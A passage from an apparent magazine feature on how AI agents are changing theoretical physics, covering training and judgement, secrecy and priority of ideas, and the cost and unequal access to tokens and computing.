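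Demers is trying to keep an open mind, however, about which of today's skills physicists will still need. Some American PhD programmes once required students to read German because important papers were written in it, and physicists dropped the requirement when it stopped being useful. Calculating may be harder to give up if it is also how people develop judgement. The evidence for this is physicists' memories of their own training, and all of them trained before there was an alternative. Comparing students who learned with and without agents would provide better evidence, but it would take years.

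Demers has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT, partly because she objects to companies training them on other people's work without credit. But her group has government funding to test AI agents on Mu2e, an experiment that will look for muons turning into electrons. She is also leading work on an AI policy statement for the American Physical Society, which expects to publish it around spring 2027. She finds that physicists agree most on the rule that people who sign a paper are responsible for its contents.

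### The case for starting now

Michael Brenner, a professor of applied mathematics and physics at Harvard, thinks there has never been a better time to be a physicist. He told Chang that he wishes he were a graduate student now. Brenner also leads scientific AI research at Google, which sells the technology. Unlike a graduate student, he already has a permanent job.

Igor Klebanov, a physicist at Princeton, has less experience with AI but says his students talk to it almost around the clock and are so absorbed that they have trouble sleeping. They tell him it is getting much smarter. This shows that some students are enthusiastic about AI, but not how much they learn from it.

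Demers describes how AI could help new undergraduates in her group, who might once have spent five months on data and faulty code before producing a meaningful plot. If AI shortens this, students could start working out much earlier which questions are interesting and how to answer them. They would then directly practise the step that agents do worst, instead of developing judgement only through years of calculation.

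Experienced physicists have a similar hope for themselves. Kagan-Kans thinks AI may let them calculate less, at least for a while, and return to more conceptual work. An old saying among physicists about quantum mechanics is "shut up and calculate", but Chandra and colleagues suggest that physicists may now need to "stop and think". Einstein's search for general relativity illustrates what they might gain, because he was much stronger at concepts than at calculation.

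So far, there is no sign in the paper counts that physicists have slowed down to think. A theorist called Moshe, commenting on Woit's post, sees a chance for people who are "out of the rat race" to improve quality. Young physicists are still in it, and they need papers to get jobs. The opportunity may also be brief. Raju expects AI to do the calculating and people to do the thinking for at least a few months, and does not know what comes afterwards. Schwartz predicts that AI will do most of the creative steps by next summer.

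### Secrecy and priority

Ideas also become easier to steal when AI can calculate quickly. Suppose a theorist has an idea that takes three months to work out. A colleague who heard about it would once have needed at least as long, so the theorist would have stayed ahead. If an agent can do the work overnight, the colleague can finish first. Karch says that people who think they have a big idea now have to be much more careful about whom they tell.

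Janna Levin's reluctance to describe her unfinished project fits this. She wants it dated to before AI could have done it, which is a new reason to care about priority, since being first used to mean being ahead of other physicists.

Secrecy hurts discovery because colleagues who never hear an idea cannot improve it or find the mistake in it. Zhou expects physicists to retreat from arXiv to private chat groups and conversations at work, and says he already meets senior physicists who no longer read arXiv. Demers fears that physicists will lose track of what is valid if they stop crediting and discussing each other's ideas. Nobody has measured how much less physicists share, and it is difficult to count people who keep their ideas to themselves.

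### Who can afford the harder problems?

Theoretical physics has long been open to people without much money because it needs no accelerator or telescope, but access to new papers used to be less equal. Sigurðsson recalls that in the 1980s the major institutes saved on postage by mailing printed preprints only to their friends, and that people fought over the copies. arXiv, which began in 1991, gave everyone with an internet connection the same papers on the same day.

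Chandra and colleagues worry that AI could make the field less equal again. The problems in their test were cheap to solve, but they expect more advanced ones to need greater resources. The known costs partly support this expectation. Astra's run of 50 problems cost $116, while each of Claude's two routes to the nine-loop amplitude cost between $1,000 and $2,000.

Chandrasekaran's theory of quantum gravity took about 400 million tokens. Astra used 37.4 million tokens on the realistic track of TheoPhysEval, at a cost of about $3.10 per million, and its tokens on the isolated track cost about $3.90 per million. At those rates, 400 million tokens would cost roughly $1,200 to $1,600. The true cost could be quite different, because companies charge much more for text a model writes than for text it rereads. This is much less than an experiment costs, but a student or a poor department might not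 be able to afford it, especially for an attempt that may fail.

Running many attempts at once costs far more. In October, Schwartz counted 20 sessions open on his computer, each with 10 to 20 agents working on a different problem, for a total of 200 to 400 agents.

Cheaper models narrow the gap somewhat. DeepSeek cost about a third as much as Astra and solved 27 of the 50 problems, while Astra solved 49. Chandra and colleagues believe that even the weakest agents would do substantially better if a physicist read their output and asked for corrections. AI can also give someone at a small university without expert colleagues a way into subjects that once required knowing the right people.

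AI companies already influence who gets the most computing. Karch has a free subscription from OpenAI. Anthropic asked Schwartz, a Harvard professor, what he would do with more tokens. He answered that he didn't know and would have to try, and the company gave them to him. A beginner who gave the same answer would be unlikely to get them.
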